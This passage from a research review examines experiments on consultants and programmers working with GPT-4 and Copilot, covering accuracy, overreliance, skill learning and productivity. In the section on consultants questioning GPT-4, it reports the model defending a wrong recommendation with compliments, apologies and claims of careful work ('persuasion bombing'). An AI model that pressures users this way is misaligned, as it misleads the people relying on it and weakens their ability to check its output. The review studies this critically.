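Outright copying can explain only about a third of the 85 wrong answers in the AI groups, though, even if everyone who copied was wrong. Of the roughly 66 self-automators, about 29 submitted GPT-4's text untouched. Many other people must have gone wrong after editing GPT-4's answer or discussing it.

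The ranking also rests on about 34 centaurs, and nobody assigned them to work that way. They may have worked as centaurs because they were already good at such cases and needed less help. If so, telling others to work like centaurs would achieve less than the ranking suggests. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, nevertheless recommend encouraging the centaur style where accuracy matters most. They also write that participants did not get differing instructions on how to work with AI, but 125 of the 244 had received the prompting overview, which may well have influenced how they used it.

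The team also suggests that centaurs deepened their business knowledge, cyborgs became better at using AI, and self-automators gained neither skill. It infers this from chats and interviews, which are weaker evidence than a later test of what people could do without GPT-4 would be. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, thinks self-automation is probably more common in ordinary offices, because the BCG consultants were motivated and knew researchers were studying their work.

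### What happened when consultants questioned GPT-4

A second follow-up paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, suggests that asking GPT-4 more questions isn't enough to prevent overreliance. Randazzo and colleagues studied 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's recommendation on the Kleding case by asking it for justification or pointing out problems.

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports that GPT-4 usually defended its original recommendation, and did so more forcefully as consultants kept challenging it. It first added statistics and supporting detail. When challenged again, it offered apologies, compliments and assurances of careful work, but kept its conclusion. If the consultant still objected, it combined claims of reliability, more logical argument and friendly language about working together. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Candelon and colleagues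 similarly report that some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work and then accepted its confident defense of a wrong answer.

The study's records contain 4,339 prompts. If the 72 consultants had written them all, each would have written about 60 in a task that took about half an hour, so the total probably covers everyone with GPT-4.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the model was GPT-4 from 2023 and that a person asked to justify an answer would also defend it. He also doubts that the case has a single correct answer. But 84.5% of the control group independently picked the same one of three brands, compared with the third expected from guessing, so consultants trained in this kind of analysis do agree on an answer. That answer might not be the best choice for a real company, since Kleding is fictional.

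The other objections are stronger. The researchers did not compare consultants who got forceful replies with a similar group who got neutral ones, so they can't say how many mistakes the persuasion caused. GPT-4 may have repeated its answer because it was working from the same misleading spreadsheet. Either way, asking the model to check itself was a poor test of this answer. The researchers suggest checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral replies, and using a separate AI system to criticize the first one's output. Checking facts outside the chat is the safest option here, because the control group solved the case by rereading the interviews.

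The evidence for overreliance is strong if the term includes trusting an answer after questioning it. There is weaker evidence that GPT-4's persuasive style caused the errors or that the overview lowered accuracy.

### How jagged is the frontier?

A jagged frontier would do little harm if workers could see which tasks lay outside it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that they can't, because large language models acquire abilities that their developers didn't plan, make mistakes that often look plausible, and come with no manual describing what they do well. Users have to find out by trial and error.

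The Kleding memo is good evidence that the frontier is uneven, because GPT-4 made consultants' analysis of the brands worse and their persuasive writing better in the same document. The comparison between the Kleding case and the shoe task is less convincing. The researchers judged the two to be similarly complex, but they couldn't compare their difficulty directly because only the Kleding case had right answers.

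The claim that workers can't see the frontier is an inference. The consultants did worse when they used GPT-4 on a familiar kind of problem, so they presumably didn't know it would mislead them. A more direct test would be to ask people beforehand which tasks they expected GPT-4 to get right. The researchers preregistered their plans, but these didn't include the jagged frontier, so it is an interpretation of the results rather than a prediction they set out to test.

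The boundary between tasks AI helps with and tasks it doesn't may also be more regular than the word "jagged" suggests. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites earlier research in which AI helped people more with creating content than with making decisions. The shoe task was mostly content creation and the choice of brand was a decision, so a manager who knew this pattern would have been suspicious of AI on the brand task.

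The experiment does not show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose both tasks for how GPT-4 handled them. They expected its poor advice on the Kleding case, but the experiment also showed that trained consultants often failed to catch the error. Measuring how often such errors arise would take a random sample of tasks from people's actual jobs. In 2023 the researchers remarked that it had been difficult to design a task on which skilled people would consistently beat the AI, so such failures may have been fairly rare in short, self-contained exercises even then.

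### Newer models

The researchers stress that the frontier moves. A task that GPT-4 failed may be easy for a later model, so the 19-point drop, measured with one version of GPT-4 from April 2023, may not hold for newer ones. The follow-up papers analyze chats from the same experiment, so they do not update this result.

Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the original study, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported in *Sign of the future* (One Useful Thing, 2026) that many things AI used to be bad at, such as math and counting the letters in a word, had become trivial, but that the frontier was still jagged. Andrej Karpathy, an AI developer whom the article quotes, argued in 2025 that this happens because developers can train models intensively on problems where a computer can verify the answer, so abilities rise sharply in those areas and more slowly elsewhere.

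If a current model solved the Kleding case, that would only show that the model can now handle this case. To find out whether people still overrely on AI, researchers would need a new case that the current model gets wrong and a control group working without AI. Overreliance could get worse as models improve, since people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

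## Consultants who could not code: Python, statistics and prediction with GPT-4

The consultants in the 2023 experiment used GPT-4 on kinds of work they already knew. In March and April 2024, BCG tested whether GPT-4 could also help its consultants do a job they had no training for. It gave them data science problems that the firm would normally pass to a specialist, who would analyze the data with computer code and statistical models. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* that consultants with GPT-4 scored well above a control group on all three problems and came close to BCG's own data scientists on two. On a short test afterwards without GPT-4, they did no better than the control group. The title compares GPT-4 to a wearable frame that supports the body only while it is worn.

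The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* under a new title, according to Boston University's page on lead author Emma Wiles. The later version reports almost the same gains but makes more cautious claims.

### Who took part and what each group received

BCG emailed all its consultants, and 986 registered for the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 493 to the AI group and 493 to the control group, balancing gender, office location, rank, degree, coding skill and experience of coding with ChatGPT. Only 573 started and 487 finished. About 30% of the finishers had never written code, about the same share could code competently, and the rest knew the basics.

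Everyone had 15 to 20 minutes of training. The AI group learned to prompt ChatGPT on technical problems. Their version ran on GPT-4 and could write and run Python code on uploaded files. The control group learned to use Google, the learning site Khan Academy, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, so the experiment compared ChatGPT with ordinary web searching rather than with working unaided.

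Participants then worked on two of three tasks, chosen at random, with up to 90 minutes for each. As a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists, who were volunteers according to BCG, did the same kind of tasks without AI. According to *Upskilling in Data Science with GenAI* (Abbadi, 2024), the plan that the team registered before the experiment, taking part counted toward consultants' career reviews, and the best performers in each group earned recognition from BCG's leaders and a small group chat with OpenAI.

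BCG's data scientists wrote the tasks with a research team at OpenAI. They wanted tasks on which ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would give a wrong answer if someone let it do the whole task.

All eight authors had ties to a company with an interest in the result. Six worked or had worked for BCG, one worked for OpenAI, and Wiles was a paid consultant to BCG during the experiment. They still published results unfavorable to ChatGPT, including the lack of learning.

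### The Python task

Participants received two data files with information about customers, orders and products, and had to write Python code to find the five customers with the highest average cost in a certain period. The code had to split columns that held several pieces of information, remove records that were incomplete, duplicated or junk, and join the two files. The instructions explained how to treat bad records, so the task mostly tested whether someone could write working code. Everyone used Google Colab, a website for running Python, which let the researchers inspect the code afterwards.

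The researchers had registered a plan to mark each answer right or wrong. But of the 167 people with ChatGPT and 133 without it who handed in work, only five found the correct answer, all of them with ChatGPT. The researchers instead made the main outcome the share of ten necessary steps each person got right, giving harder steps more weight.

Wiles and colleagues changed their main outcome after seeing the data, which is normally a warning sign because it lets researchers choose the measure that looks best. They disclosed the change and had a good reason for it. Nearly everyone scored zero on the original measure, so it couldn't distinguish someone who got nine steps right from someone who got stuck opening the files. But the result on that measure would have been weak. If ChatGPT had made no difference, all five correct answers would still have fallen in the same group about 7% of the time.

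On the new measure, the difference was very large. On a scale where 0 means no points and 100 is the data scientists' average, the control group scored 37 and the AI group scored 86. The gain of 49 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 42 to 56. The researchers also scored three stages of the task separately:

| Stage of the Python task | Control group, out of 100 | AI group, out of 100 | Gain |
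|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and cleaning the data (steps 1–3) | 74 | 94 | 20 |
| Correcting the data (steps 4–5) | 36 | 80 | 44 |
| Merging and filtering (steps 6–10) | 18 | 92 | 74 |

The gain grew with each stage, partly because many people without ChatGPT never reached the later ones. Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) write in *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, BCG's own article on the experiment, that people working without AI often got little further than opening the files and cleaning the first fields. ChatGPT probably helped most here by getting people past obstacles that would otherwise have stopped them.

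The AI group was weakest at correcting the data, which may help explain why 162 of its 167 members still got the final answer wrong. Suppose, for example, that a typing error gives one customer an order costing 999,999. Code that joins and filters the files correctly but keeps that order would put the wrong customer at the top of a manager's list of the five best customers. It could still earn a high score for getting nine of ten steps right.

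BCG argues that consultants with ChatGPT could do more than either the consultants or the AI alone. The Python task supports the first comparison but not the second. ChatGPT would have failed to find the right customers by itself, and nearly everyone who used it failed too. Wiles and colleagues give no step-by-step score for GPT-4 working alone, so it is unclear how much the model contributed to the AI group's score of 86.

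### Did the AI group match the data scientists?

The 2024 paper concludes that the AI group did as well as the data scientists on the Python task, because the 14-point gap between them was not quite statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 points behind the data scientists to 2 points ahead, which is consistent with no gap or a large one. Judging by the sample sizes in the paper, only about 31 data scientists did this task, so the benchmark is also imprecise.

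The later version, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, drops the claim and rejects the idea that the AI group performed as well as expert data scientists. It still reports that AI users who already had some coding skill matched the experts on the Python and statistics tasks.

The data scientists also couldn't use AI, though a firm choosing between a consultant and a data scientist for a project would presumably let either of them use ChatGPT. The experiment shows how close a consultant with GPT-4 came to a specialist without it, which is a smaller gap than if both had used it.

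### Statistics: finding mistakes in AI-written analysis

The second task tested whether participants could understand and check a statistical analysis. They first had to find the flaws in a plan, of the kind ChatGPT might produce, for a model predicting whether a couple would take out a mortgage. They then interpreted charts showing a model's errors, chose methods for sorting data points into categories, and calculated probabilities in a story about a missing delivery truck.

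The AI group scored 88 points, compared with 68 for the control group, but was still 12 points behind the data scientists, a statistically significant gap. Most of the improvement came from spotting errors, where ChatGPT raised scores by 39 points. It raised them by 19 points on questions about charts and categories, and by 7 points on probability, where the control group was already fairly strong.

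This looks very different from the Kleding case, in which consultants with GPT-4 often accepted its bad advice. One likely reason is that this task asked people to look for mistakes, whereas in the Kleding case they had to think of doing so themselves.

The statistics scores depend partly on an AI grader. GPT-4 Turbo marked the parts of all three tasks that had no simple right or wrong answer, such as free-text explanations. Because it belongs to the same family of models as ChatGPT, it might give overly high marks to explanations that ChatGPT helped write. A data scientist checked the automatic grading, and on the shoe task in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, GPT-4's marks and human graders' marks showed similar gains in points. Serious bias therefore seems unlikely, although the two experiments asked for quite different kinds of answers.

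### Prediction: how surprising was a soccer match?

For the third task, participants received historical data on international soccer matches, including the teams, score, tournament type and whether the game was played at a neutral site. They had to build a model that measured how predictable each match was, as if planning an investment strategy, and identify the most surprising result. There were many possible approaches and no single correct answer.

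The researchers scored each participant on how close their ratings of the matches were to the nearest data scientist's. The control group scored 57 and the AI group 74, a gain of 17 points. The 2024 abstract gives 18 points, after adjusting for participants' background.

The remaining 26-point gap to the data scientists is harder to interpret. Each data scientist's answer was among those used for comparison, so it matched itself perfectly and the group's average error was zero by definition. A fairer benchmark would be the distance from each data scientist's answer to the nearest one by a colleague, which would surely be above zero. Closeness to an expert's answer is also an imperfect measure of prediction quality, because a model unlike the experts' could predict better than all of theirs and still score badly.

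A second measure, based on the methods people chose, avoids some of these problems, and the AI group scored 13 points higher on it than the control group. BCG reports that people with ChatGPT were 15 percentage points more likely to choose machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past data, and to apply it properly. That supports the idea that GPT-4 led people to better methods, even if it didn't bring them to a specialist's level.

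| | Python | Statistics | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group's score (data scientists = 100) | 37 | 68 | 57 |
| AI group's score | 86 | 88 | 74 |
| Gain in points, with 95% confidence interval | 49 (42 to 56) | 20 (15 to 25) | 17 (9 to 25) |
| Control group's average minutes | 78 | 63 | 68 |
| Change in minutes with AI | −9 | +2 (not significant) | −14 |

ChatGPT cut the time spent on the Python task by 11% and on the prediction task by 21%. As in the shoe task, the 90-minute limit probably makes the time saved on Python look smaller than it was. BCG also reports that AI users finished the Python task about 10% faster than the data scientists.

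ChatGPT saved no time on the statistics task. Participants were not allowed to paste the questions or images into ChatGPT or Google, so AI users had to work out what to ask in their own words. The gain in accuracy on this task may be smaller than it would have been in ordinary use, when people can paste questions in.

### Which consultants gained the most

To see who gained most, Wiles and colleagues grouped people by how much coding experience they reported before the experiment. Like years of schooling, this measure largely avoids regression to the mean. The scores in the table are calculated from the paper's regression results and use the same scale as above.

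| Coding experience | Python: without AI → with AI | Statistics: without AI → with AI | Prediction: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never coded | 29 → 84 (+55) | 55 → 86 (+31) | 57 → 66 (+9) |
| Knew the basics | 36 → 78 (+42) | 65 → 82 (+17) | 57 → 71 (+14) |
| Could code competently | 44 → 95 (+51) | 79 → 95 (+16) | 53 → 80 (+27) |

Only the statistics task shows a clear equalizing effect. People who had never coded gained about twice as much as the other two groups, and the differences were statistically significant.

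ChatGPT raised Python scores a great deal for all three groups, but it isn't clear from the data which group gained most. The 2024 paper describes the gains on Python, too, as largest for the least experienced. People who had never coded did gain the most, 55 points, compared with 42 for those who knew the basics and 51 for competent coders, but their lead over each of the other groups is not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the 4-point difference between them and competent coders runs from about 20 points in favor of the beginners to 13 points in favor of the competent coders.

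On the prediction task, by contrast, competent coders gained 27 points, while people who had never coded gained 9, a gain that chance could easily explain. The difference between the two groups' gains was not statistically significant, but it does not fit a general rule that AI helps beginners most. Having a degree in statistics, economics, mathematics or data science made no significant difference to the gain on any of the tasks.

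But BCG found in the same results that AI users with moderate coding experience scored 10 to 20 points higher on all three tasks than those with little or none, even where the task needed no code. Sack and colleagues suggest that learning to code teaches an "engineering mindset", the habit of breaking a problem into parts and checking each one.

The evidence for this is weak because coding experience was not randomly assigned. On the statistics task, experienced coders in the control group also scored much higher than beginners, so they may have known more statistics. The prediction task is more suggestive because experience made hardly any difference without ChatGPT but seemed to matter with it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Data Analysis*, a small randomized trial at a public health institute in which both groups used ChatGPT, provides some outside support. Participants' comments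 indicated that knowing statistics and programming helped them notice and fix ChatGPT's mistakes.

Consultants regularly clean data with tools such as Excel, so the beginners in the BCG experiment knew what a correct result should look like even if they couldn't write the code for it. Beginners without that background might accept obviously wrong output and gain less from GPT-4.

### What the dropouts could change

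Attrition is the most obvious weakness of the experiment. Half of those assigned to a group never finished, and the AI group kept more of its members:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 493 | 493 |
| Started | 298 | 275 |
| Finished the first task | 270 | 241 |
| Finished both tasks | 260 | 227 |
| Finished both, as a share of those assigned | 52.7% | 46.0% |

Wiles and colleagues report that the difference in dropout between the groups was not significant, with a 13% probability of arising by chance. That figure appears to come from testing whether the 487 finishers split evenly between the groups. The usual method, comparing the two groups' finishing rates, gives a probability of about 4%, so dropout was probably uneven.

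That could understate the benefit if the consultants who would have quit without ChatGPT were struggling, or overstate it if they were strong but impatient.

The researchers dealt with this by calculating Lee bounds, which show how far uneven dropout could have moved a result. Suppose 85 of every 100 people in the AI group hand in a task and only 78 in the control group do. The method assumes the extra seven would have quit without ChatGPT, but the data don't show which people they are. So it first removes the seven best scores from the AI group, which gives the lowest plausible effect, and then removes the seven worst instead, which gives the highest. This assumes that ChatGPT never caused anyone to quit who would otherwise have finished.

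Bounds that account for uneven dropout barely changed the results, so it can't explain the improvement. The gain was between 47 and 56 points on Python, 19 and 20 on statistics, and 16 and 20 on prediction.

However, the method can't show whether the finishers resemble everyone else. About 31% of finishers were proficient coders, compared with about 21% of those who dropped out. The experiment also had far fewer participants than the roughly 900 in its registered plan. The results describe consultants who volunteered and finished two demanding tasks, and people with less skill or patience might do worse with or without ChatGPT.

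### More trust in GPT-4, and less idea of its limits

Before and after the tasks, participants saw a set of problems and estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve each one. This tests whether people can see the jagged frontier. Evidence from the 2023 experiment was indirect, because it came from consultants' mistakes. The researchers expected that an afternoon with ChatGPT would teach people where its limits were, but it made their estimates worse.

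The final survey had seven problems, and GPT-4 could usually solve three of them. It could write a web page with a rotating American flag, help with crossword clues and work out who lost a particular Super Bowl. It almost never solved the other four, which were choosing the best move in tic-tac-toe, drawing the word "hello" with typed symbols, splitting a restaurant bill by what each person ordered, and picking out cities with an even-numbered population.

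On those four, the AI group's estimates of GPT-4's chance of success were 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group's. Neither group was good at telling which problems GPT-4 could solve. Averaged across the paper's figures, the control group gave GPT-4 a 74% chance on the problems it could solve and a 70% chance on those it couldn't, while the AI group gave it 77% on both.

These problems have little to do with data science, so the AI group may have reasoned that a tool that had helped with hard technical work could handle a simple game. That is an understandable mistake, and people could easily make it at work. This experiment covers only a few hours, and two days or two months of use might correct the mistake.

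Overconfidence in GPT-4 also did little visible harm. People who overrated it at the start gained almost as much from it on Python as everyone else, and their smaller gain on statistics was only borderline significant. Consultants who judged its abilities well beforehand gained about 20 points more than others on the prediction task, the only task where this difference was statistically significant. BCG recommends regular checks on generalists' work and easy access to an expert, because an overconfident generalist may not know when to ask for help.

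### Doing the task was not learning it

At the end, everyone answered five questions on coding, statistics and machine learning without ChatGPT. For example, they had to identify ways of selecting rows in Python and calculate the chance of three heads in three coin tosses. Wiles and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any question. In each group, 35% of those who had started the experiment answered the Python question correctly.

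The 2024 abstract concludes that little to no knowledge remains once people lose access to ChatGPT. The later version reports only that there was no evidence the AI group did better. The later wording fits the data better because the comparison group had also spent hours on the tasks, so both groups might have learned something, or neither.

Participants were randomly assigned tasks, and those who got the Python task did no better on the Python question than those who did not, with or without ChatGPT. So an hour or so of practice taught people nothing that showed up on this question, even when they did the work themselves. That weakens the idea that ChatGPT got in the way of learning.

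One result in the paper's appendix points in that direction. On a question about machine learning, 83% of control group members who had done the prediction task answered correctly, compared with 68% of those who had not. In the AI group the figures were 68% and 74%, so practice seems to have helped only the people who worked without ChatGPT. But the other four questions showed no such clear pattern, so chance is a plausible explanation.

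The test was also weak because it had few questions, came straight after the tasks, and was unannounced. BCG notes that repeated practice or a reward for learning might have changed the result.

The experiment measured quiz answers and didn't have participants write another program without ChatGPT, so it doesn't establish the claim in Neely (2026), *The skill was in the tool, not the person*, that the improvement disappeared along with the tool. The essay, which discusses the journal version published on October 26, 2026, is sounder in its practical advice that managers can't assume a junior employee who produces senior-level work with AI has become more skilled.

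### Later trials on AI and learning

The closest later parallel is *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with 673 apprentices in their final year of IT training at twelve German vocational schools. Some of them had access to AI for tasks within their curriculum and for tasks deliberately beyond it. On the tasks beyond their training, AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points, which is good evidence that the BCG result wasn't limited to elite consultants or to GPT-4. Immediately afterwards, the apprentices with AI also understood the tasks as well as those without it.

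Other experiments did find harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse than those who had never had it, and gave up more often. The researchers think that instant answers make people less willing to struggle with a problem. The trials measured the effect right after people lost access, so they don't show how long it lasts.

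The tool's design also matters. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practiced with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without AI, but 17% lower on the exam. A second chatbot, which guided students through a problem instead of giving the solution, raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores. BCG's consultants worked under time pressure with a standard version of ChatGPT, which is closer to the first chatbot.

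All of these tests took place soon after people had used AI, and most involved students or trainees. A three-month randomized trial with practicing patent attorneys comes closer to a real job. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that regular AI use improved the quality of everyone's work. Senior lawyers who had used AI for 90 days also showed better judgment than senior lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers gained no skill on average, but they had more strong results and more weak ones. David Autor, an MIT economist who worked on the trial, told *Fortune* that young professionals need to beware of "the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

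## Professional programmers with coding assistants

The BCG consultants who wrote Python with ChatGPT were amateur programmers. Professional programmers adopted AI earlier than most office workers, and researchers were already timing their work with it before GPT-4 came out. Study results range from one task finished in less than half the time with AI to tasks that took a fifth longer.

Most of the early trials tested GitHub Copilot, whose underlying model changed over the years. It first ran on Codex, which *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (Nettur, Karpurapu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a version of GPT-3 made for writing code. By the time of that review, Copilot also had a chat window that ran on GPT-4o. No trial in this field is known to have used the original GPT-4. The tools ran on Codex, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude or a model the researchers didn't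 name, so some were weaker than GPT-4 and some were stronger.

### The 2022 Copilot experiment

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 programmers through the freelancing website Upwork in May and June 2022. They had to write a simple HTTP server in JavaScript, a program that sends back a web page when it receives a request for one. The AI group of 45 got Copilot, then running on Codex, and a one-minute video about it. The control group of 50 could search the web as usual. Everyone could see the twelve automatic tests their code had to pass. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

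Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161. That is 55.8% less time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%), equivalent to 126% more output per hour. Four people, all in the control group, took more than 300 minutes, but the result held when they were excluded.

Peng and colleagues conclude that less experienced programmers benefited more, though a link as strong as the one they found would arise by chance about 6% of the time. They point out that one standard task is very different from working on a large project with colleagues, and that they didn't measure the quality of the code beyond the twelve tests. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

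### ANZ Bank: twelve Python problems

ANZ, an Australian bank with more than 5,000 engineers, tested Copilot on Python in June and July 2023. *The Impact of AI Tool on Engineering at ANZ Bank* (Chatterjee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool as built on GPT technology and refined with public code from GitHub, but does not name the model. This version of Copilot completed code inside the editor, so it probably ran on a weaker model than GPT-4.

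More than 100 engineers took part. They used Copilot however they liked for two weeks, then spent two weeks on a controlled comparison with six short Python algorithm problems a week. A randomly chosen half had Copilot in the first week and the other half in the second. Those without it could still search the web or use Stack Overflow. Because everyone was supposed to work both with and without Copilot, the comparison depends much less on whether one half happened to contain better programmers.

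The engineers timed themselves and filled in a survey after each problem. They averaged 31.0 minutes per problem without Copilot and 17.9 minutes with it, which is 42% less time, or about 73% more problems an hour. The median fell from 20 minutes to 10. They also spent a smaller share of their time debugging, which took no more than a fifth of the time for 53% of the answers written with Copilot and 29% of those written without it.

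The study's weak point is how few engineers did the work. If 100 people had each solved twelve problems, the bank would have had 1,200 answers, but it got 200. The researchers removed six duplicates and 22 cases where the engineer couldn't solve the problem, leaving 172. The formal test of the time saving gave a clear result, but it included only 22 engineers, all of whom had volunteered for a Copilot trial and stuck with it. Chatterjee and colleagues also don't report how many of the 22 failed attempts involved Copilot. The averages leave out the time spent on those attempts, so the estimated time saving is biased if failure rates differed with and without Copilot.

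### Did beginners at ANZ gain the most?

The engineers rated their own Python skill. The bank merged the few "novices" into the beginners and the few "experts" into the advanced group.

| Python skill | Minutes without Copilot | Minutes with Copilot | Time saved | Minutes saved | Answers without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 20.1 | 9.6 | 52% | 10.5 | 14 / 12 |
| Intermediate | 28.6 | 16.7 | 42% | 11.9 | 40 / 51 |
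| Advanced | 39.8 | 23.7 | 40% | 16.1 | 28 / 27 |

Beginners gained the most in percentage terms, but advanced programmers saved the most minutes. This may be why the paper describes expert programmers as the ones Copilot helped most, although beginners have the largest improvement in its table.

The first column is more puzzling, because without Copilot the advanced programmers took twice as long as the beginners. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that some people may have misjudged their skill. Beginners may also have handed in only the easy problems, leaving the hard ones they abandoned out of the data. Either way, the three rows probably don't compare people of different skill on the same work. Beginners also gave only 26 answers, so I would not count the table as evidence of an equalizing effect. The similar claim that Copilot helped most on hard problems rests on ten answers.

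### Was the code any better?

ANZ ran the submitted code through unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right output, and through SonarQube, which scans code for faults.

Code written with Copilot passed about 13% more of its unit tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scanner found fewer bugs in it and fewer "code smells", meaning passages that work but make a program harder to maintain. Chatterjee and colleagues report both reductions as significant, using data from 17 engineers. However, they ran one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement and halve the p-value. With the more common two-sided test, the p-value for bugs would be about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 limit, while the reduction in code smells would still be significant.

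They also concede that the problems were so short that they left little room for bugs. The trial was inconclusive on security. Each week included one problem that invited an unsafe solution, such as a weak way of storing passwords, but the scanner flagged a security hole only once in the whole data set.

ANZ rolled Copilot out anyway, and later reported that 3,200 engineers had it and that more than half of them used its programming suggestions in a single month. iTnews' *ANZ examines uneven benefits from AI-augmented coding* reports that Tim Hogarth, the bank's chief technology officer and a co-author of the paper, told a GitHub event in 2024 that the bank had not settled on a way to measure the tool's collective value. Some teams were getting more out of it than others.

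### RealHumanEval: the same tasks with different models

ANZ tested only one tool, so its trial can't show how much the underlying model matters. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave people different models for the same Python tasks. Of the 243 participants, 80% were computer science students and 11% worked in software development, although about two thirds reported at least two years of professional programming experience.

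Participants had 35 minutes to solve as many short tasks as they could in an online editor. A control group of 39 worked without AI. The others, in groups of about 25 to 35, got either suggestions inside the editor or a chat window. The models were a small and a large version of Meta's free CodeLlama, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After OpenAI released GPT-4o, the researchers added a group that used it in the chat window. Nobody could use Google, so the control group had no help, unlike the one at ANZ.

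The control group took about 400 seconds per task. The table shows how each model changed that time and how helpful its users rated it on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model | Change in seconds per task | Probability of such a gap by chance | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, small | +10 | (no saving) | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama, large | −64 | 12% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 | 4% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 | 10% | 6.9 |

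Only the time saved with GPT-3.5, about a fifth, was statistically significant. GPT-4o, by far the strongest model, saved 15%, and its users were not significantly faster than those who chatted with GPT-3.5. The GPT-4o group is the closest any of these studies comes to testing GPT-4, but it is also the weakest comparison in the experiment, because its members joined later and the researchers could not randomly assign them along with everyone else.

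No model significantly raised the number of tasks people finished. Participants completed 3.6 tasks on average, so cutting time by 20% would add only about one more, a difference that groups of 30 are too small to detect reliably.

Across all the models, AI cut the time for data manipulation, such as rearranging a table, by 26% and the time for editing existing code by 17%, but it increased the time for algorithm problems by 11%. ANZ's problems were also algorithmic, yet Copilot appeared to cut the time there by 42%. The experiments' different rules probably explain much of this gap. Mozannar and colleagues picked tasks that no model could solve perfectly, and the AI didn't receive the task description unless the participant typed it in. They wanted to imitate real work, where the programmer knows what the program is for but the AI hasn't been given that information.

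### Copilot in the daily work of nearly 5,000 developers

Short tasks leave out most of a programmer's job, including meetings, old code and code review. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed three randomized trials that Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large, anonymous electronics manufacturer ran on their own developers in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft's trial began before ChatGPT was released. All three tested the Copilot of those years, which completed code as the developer typed.

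The main measure was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review before it becomes part of the product. It is a natural unit of programming work, though not finished software.

| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in pull requests | 95% confidence interval (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
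| Microsoft | 1,746 | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 320 | July – Dec 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Anonymous company | 3,054 | Sept – Oct 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three | 4,867 after exclusions | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The commonly quoted 26% gain is a combined estimate that gives more weight to the more precise trials, so Microsoft's trial has nearly two thirds of the weight. The estimate is compatible with gains from 6% to 46%, and only Microsoft's trial shows a statistically significant gain on its own.

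### Why thousands of developers still gave a vague answer

Programmers' weekly output varies enormously, and in most weeks most developers in the data completed no pull requests. The larger problem was that many people with access to Copilot didn't use it.

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 brought that to 42.5%, and by April so many people in the control group were asking for Copilot that Microsoft ended the trial early. At the anonymous company, teams got access at random dates, but everyone had it within six weeks. Across the three companies, 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot.

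The 26% is therefore an estimate for developers who took up Copilot because of the offer, and it comes from dividing the difference in output by the difference in Copilot use. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers who had been offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group, and the share using Copilot averaged only about 18 percentage points higher among them. If the offer affected output only by getting people to use Copilot, those additional users must account for the whole difference, so their gain was 3.9% divided by 0.18, or about 22%. (The 27% in the table comes from a refined version that covers a longer period and gives more weight to weeks when the groups differed most in their use of Copilot.) Dividing by 0.18 multiplies both the measured difference and its random noise by more than five.

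A manager who only offers the tool would see a gain closer to the average across all developers offered it, whether or not they used it. At Microsoft and Accenture together, the offer raised pull requests by an estimated 4.7% in the early months, with an interval from about −2% to +12%.

Cui and colleagues also disclose a second Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Nobody recorded which participants used Copilot. Under a cautious assumption about usage, the estimated effect is a 39% drop in pull requests, but this estimate is too uncertain to mean much. Including this trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

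The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved about 10% more of the pull requests they saw from Copilot users. At Accenture, the share of successful builds fell by 17%. A build turns code into a program that can run, and it fails if the code contains certain errors. Copilot users there ran nearly twice as many builds, so they may have been accepting suggestions and then running builds to check whether they worked, which takes little effort but produces more failures.

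### Did newer staff gain more?

Only Microsoft's data include each developer's tenure at the company. Cui and colleagues split the developers at the median tenure, which was between two and four years. Pull requests rose by 39% among the newer half and by 13% among the longer-serving half. When they split developers by rank, the increase was 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones.
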